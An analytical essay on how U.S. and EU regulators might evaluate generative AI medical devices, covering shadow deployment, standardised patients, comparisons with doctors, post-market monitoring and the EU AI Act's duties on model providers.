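Shadow deployment is like the silent mode that Youssef and colleagues recommended for hospitals. It works well for a product that writes consultation notes, which can listen to a real consultation and write a note that nobody sees at the time. A reviewer can later compare that note with the doctor's. The cases are current and in their true proportions for that clinic, and a bad note harms no one.

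A chatbot for patients is much harder to test through shadow deployment, because its reply affects what the patient types next. The company could have a nurse answer the patient while the chatbot drafts a hidden reply at each turn. But each draft would respond to a conversation the nurse had guided, with the nurse's questions already answered. The test might show only that the chatbot gives good advice once someone else has gathered the facts. Giving the models complete scenarios in the Oxford study had the same weakness. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence. The answer will probably depend on whether the device takes part in the conversation.

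Using standardised patients involves the opposite compromise. These are actors whom medical schools use to examine students, and they can answer whatever the device asks. But somebody has to choose the illnesses and write the scripts, so the proportions are artificial. The number of conversations can also overstate the amount of evidence. If actors perform 20 scripts 50 times each, and outcomes within a script have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 conversations provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. By the rule of three, even a test with no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 5%. Adding new scripts would help far more than repeating the same ones.

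The FDA accepts that these studies may lack the statistical power to measure effectiveness in the traditional way and asks how companies should choose sample sizes. Lenz finds the five methods reasonable and well established for other devices, and expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the difficult part. Innolitics proposes having a language model grade most outputs and people check a subsample. This makes large samples practical, but to measure rare failures, people would still have to check every output the model flagged.

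### Compared with whom?

Open-ended questions often have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing a device's answers with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a "median clinician". Digital Health Insights doubts that this "average clinician" standard settles who is liable for harm or would satisfy patients who are unsure about the technology. The median clinician's error rate also depends on which patients the clinician sees, so the comparison is fair only if the device is tested on the same mix of cases.

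The agency also asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care people would get without it, which might be a delayed appointment or nothing. ATA Action, the advocacy arm of the American Telemedicine Association, strongly favours this. Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, reports that the group argues the realistic alternative in many rural and poor areas is a wait of months or no care, so it is unfair to compare a tool with a prompt visit to an attentive doctor.

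Suppose a device mishandles 4% of cases, a doctor mishandles 2%, and people with no access to a doctor mishandle 10%. If the device replaces whatever care people have now, it reduces mishandled cases overall only if more than a quarter of its users have no doctor. The same device, with the same answers, could help in one county and do harm in another. ATA Action's standard is reasonable, but a company that relies on it should have to show who uses its device. It should also report what happens to people who have a doctor and use the device instead.

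### The comparison with doctors

The FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet, so a device that accepts open-ended questions may not need such a test either. In support of evaluating competence, the discussion paper cites articles by Patel and Blumenthal and by Freyer and colleagues, and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel. Eglovitch quotes the paper's summary of two recent studies, which judged generative AI "too broad, adaptive, and opaque" for the current rules and proposed regulation modelled on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting.

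A licensing exam covers only a small sample of medicine, but people can reasonably trust the result because they already know a good deal about the candidates. Medical schools teach a broadly similar curriculum, and students spend years with patients before they practise alone. A candidate who knows the right dose of insulin has almost certainly learned to notice when a patient is confused and sweating, even if the exam doesn't test for it. Senior doctors then supervise new ones and can correct weaknesses that the exam missed. Studies have also linked higher exam scores to somewhat better outcomes for doctors' later patients.

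A model has had no such apprenticeship, so a correct answer on insulin is weaker evidence of how it will handle the confused patient. The Oxford study showed that a model can have the medical knowledge and still fail to get the facts from a patient. Models' scores on different benchmarks are correlated, but this correlation may not extend to a conversation with a frightened person.

Supervision is easier to reproduce, at least in a hospital, where shadow deployment and regular review by clinicians resemble a doctor's first years on the wards. No one supervises a chatbot that a patient uses at home. The supervised version of a model may also be out of use within months, whereas a doctor remains the same person after training.

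There is almost no evidence that benchmark scores predict patients' outcomes. OpenAI has compared forecasts of bad replies with later rates of bad replies, but not with what happened to people's health. Regulators could collect the missing evidence by recording each device's test results and comparing them with its later performance. They would need many devices, because even with 30, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.7. The FDA has authorised at most a handful of devices built on general-purpose models.

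The comparison with doctors also leaves out how errors spread. If 1% of doctors don't know about a dangerous drug interaction, roughly 1% of the patients exposed to it will have one of those doctors, but if a model used by everybody has the same gap, all of those patients are at risk. A pass mark that is tolerable for thousands of doctors may therefore be too low for one model that does all their work.

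A model is in one respect easier to examine than a human candidate, because testers can give it 100,000 cases or repeat one case in a hundred different wordings. A regulator that copied the structure of a medical exam would lose this advantage if it also copied the exam's length.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants to drop the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general or humanlike ability. It proposes that companies show how a device performs in its intended use, where it is unreliable and what they have done about it. The Chamber's members would benefit from narrower tests, but Raji and colleagues, who had no such interest, made a similar argument against tests of general ability. Lenz considers the new vocabulary largely a different name for verification and validation, the usual checks that a device meets its specifications and its users' needs.

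If she is right, the comparison with doctors matters less than it seems, because a company would still choose tests that fit the device's intended use. The comparison would matter if a good exam result became a reason to skip testing a task the device performs. A licence allows a doctor to treat conditions that weren't on the exam, but there isn't yet enough evidence to give models the same permission.

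### More monitoring, less testing?

A product with no users has no past conversations to sample, so a company may not get a representative sample until after it starts selling the device. The FDA asks whether it could sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. It describes three forms of monitoring. A company could repeat its benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, watch for changes in the users, the data or the model that might worsen performance, or have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, which is a form of deployment sampling.

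Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorised, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It describes a study before sale as a snapshot of one version and one population, taken months before launch, and says that monitoring finds failures nobody could have predicted. Its clients would benefit from cheaper studies before sale, but the description is fair, and Van Calster and colleagues said much the same about validation at a single site.

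Failures can harm patients before reviewers find them. If clinicians review a random 2% of conversations and recognise every failure they see, the first one they see will be, on average, the 50th to occur. This average is the same however rare the failure is. With 10,000 conversations a day, 50 failures would take about five days to occur at a failure rate of 0.1%, and well over a year at 0.001%. If the reviewers recognise only half of the failures they review, the average rises to 100.

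Monitoring is a better substitute for advance testing where a wrong answer does little harm. Earlier access to a useful product may justify fifty confusing explanations of a blood result, but it would not justify telling fifty stroke patients to rest at home. The FDA could use its own scale of consequences to decide where to allow the substitution. Reviewing every conversation that mentions a possible emergency would catch failures sooner, though it would miss emergencies that neither the patient nor the device recognised. The FDA also asks whether another AI system could do some of the monitoring and, if so, how to evaluate that system.

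Companies may not get the exchange even if the FDA endorses it. Lenz notes that earlier guidance already allowed companies to resolve some questions about a device with data collected after sale, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this.

In an earlier consultation, the trade group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements, saying that "there is no one-size-fits all approach", Healthcare Dive reports. The American Hospital Association suggested that companies could submit detailed monitoring plans to speed up clearance, according to 24x7. The two positions can be reconciled, since AdvaMed could accept such plans as an option while opposing a requirement for every device.

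Clinicians are more concerned about who does the work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This is true of the model and its test results, but only the hospital knows its patients and what happened to them, so developers can't monitor outcomes without its help. Making developers pay for local checks, including at small hospitals, would account for both the developer's knowledge of the model and the hospital's knowledge of its patients.

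### What Europe asks of the model itself

The FDA would test the finished device and let the model's developer contribute voluntarily. The EU AI Act also puts duties on the developer. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

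Article 55 does not require representative test data. Article 10 does, but it applies to high-risk systems with an intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no such purpose against which to judge whether a sample is representative. The articles also differ because they address different kinds of harm. A model that a terrorist could use to make a biological weapon is dangerous even if almost nobody asks it for one, and a random sample of conversations would probably contain no such request.

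The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a more detailed, voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that providers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Providers can use methods such as question sets, simulated tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. Under the code, tests should also have external validity, meaning that their results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Providers can support this by documenting how the test differs from real conditions. External validity is the code's closest equivalent to representativeness, but the code does not require providers to sample test cases in proportion to how the model is used.

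Neither approach fully covers an ordinary chatbot that answers medical questions without claiming to be a medical device. The FDA regulates devices, not generative AI as such, and Covington notes that the discussion paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices. In Europe, a chatbot's developer might have to test whether its model helps people build weapons, but unless the product has a medical purpose, device law wouldn't require a test on a representative sample of the health questions people ask it.
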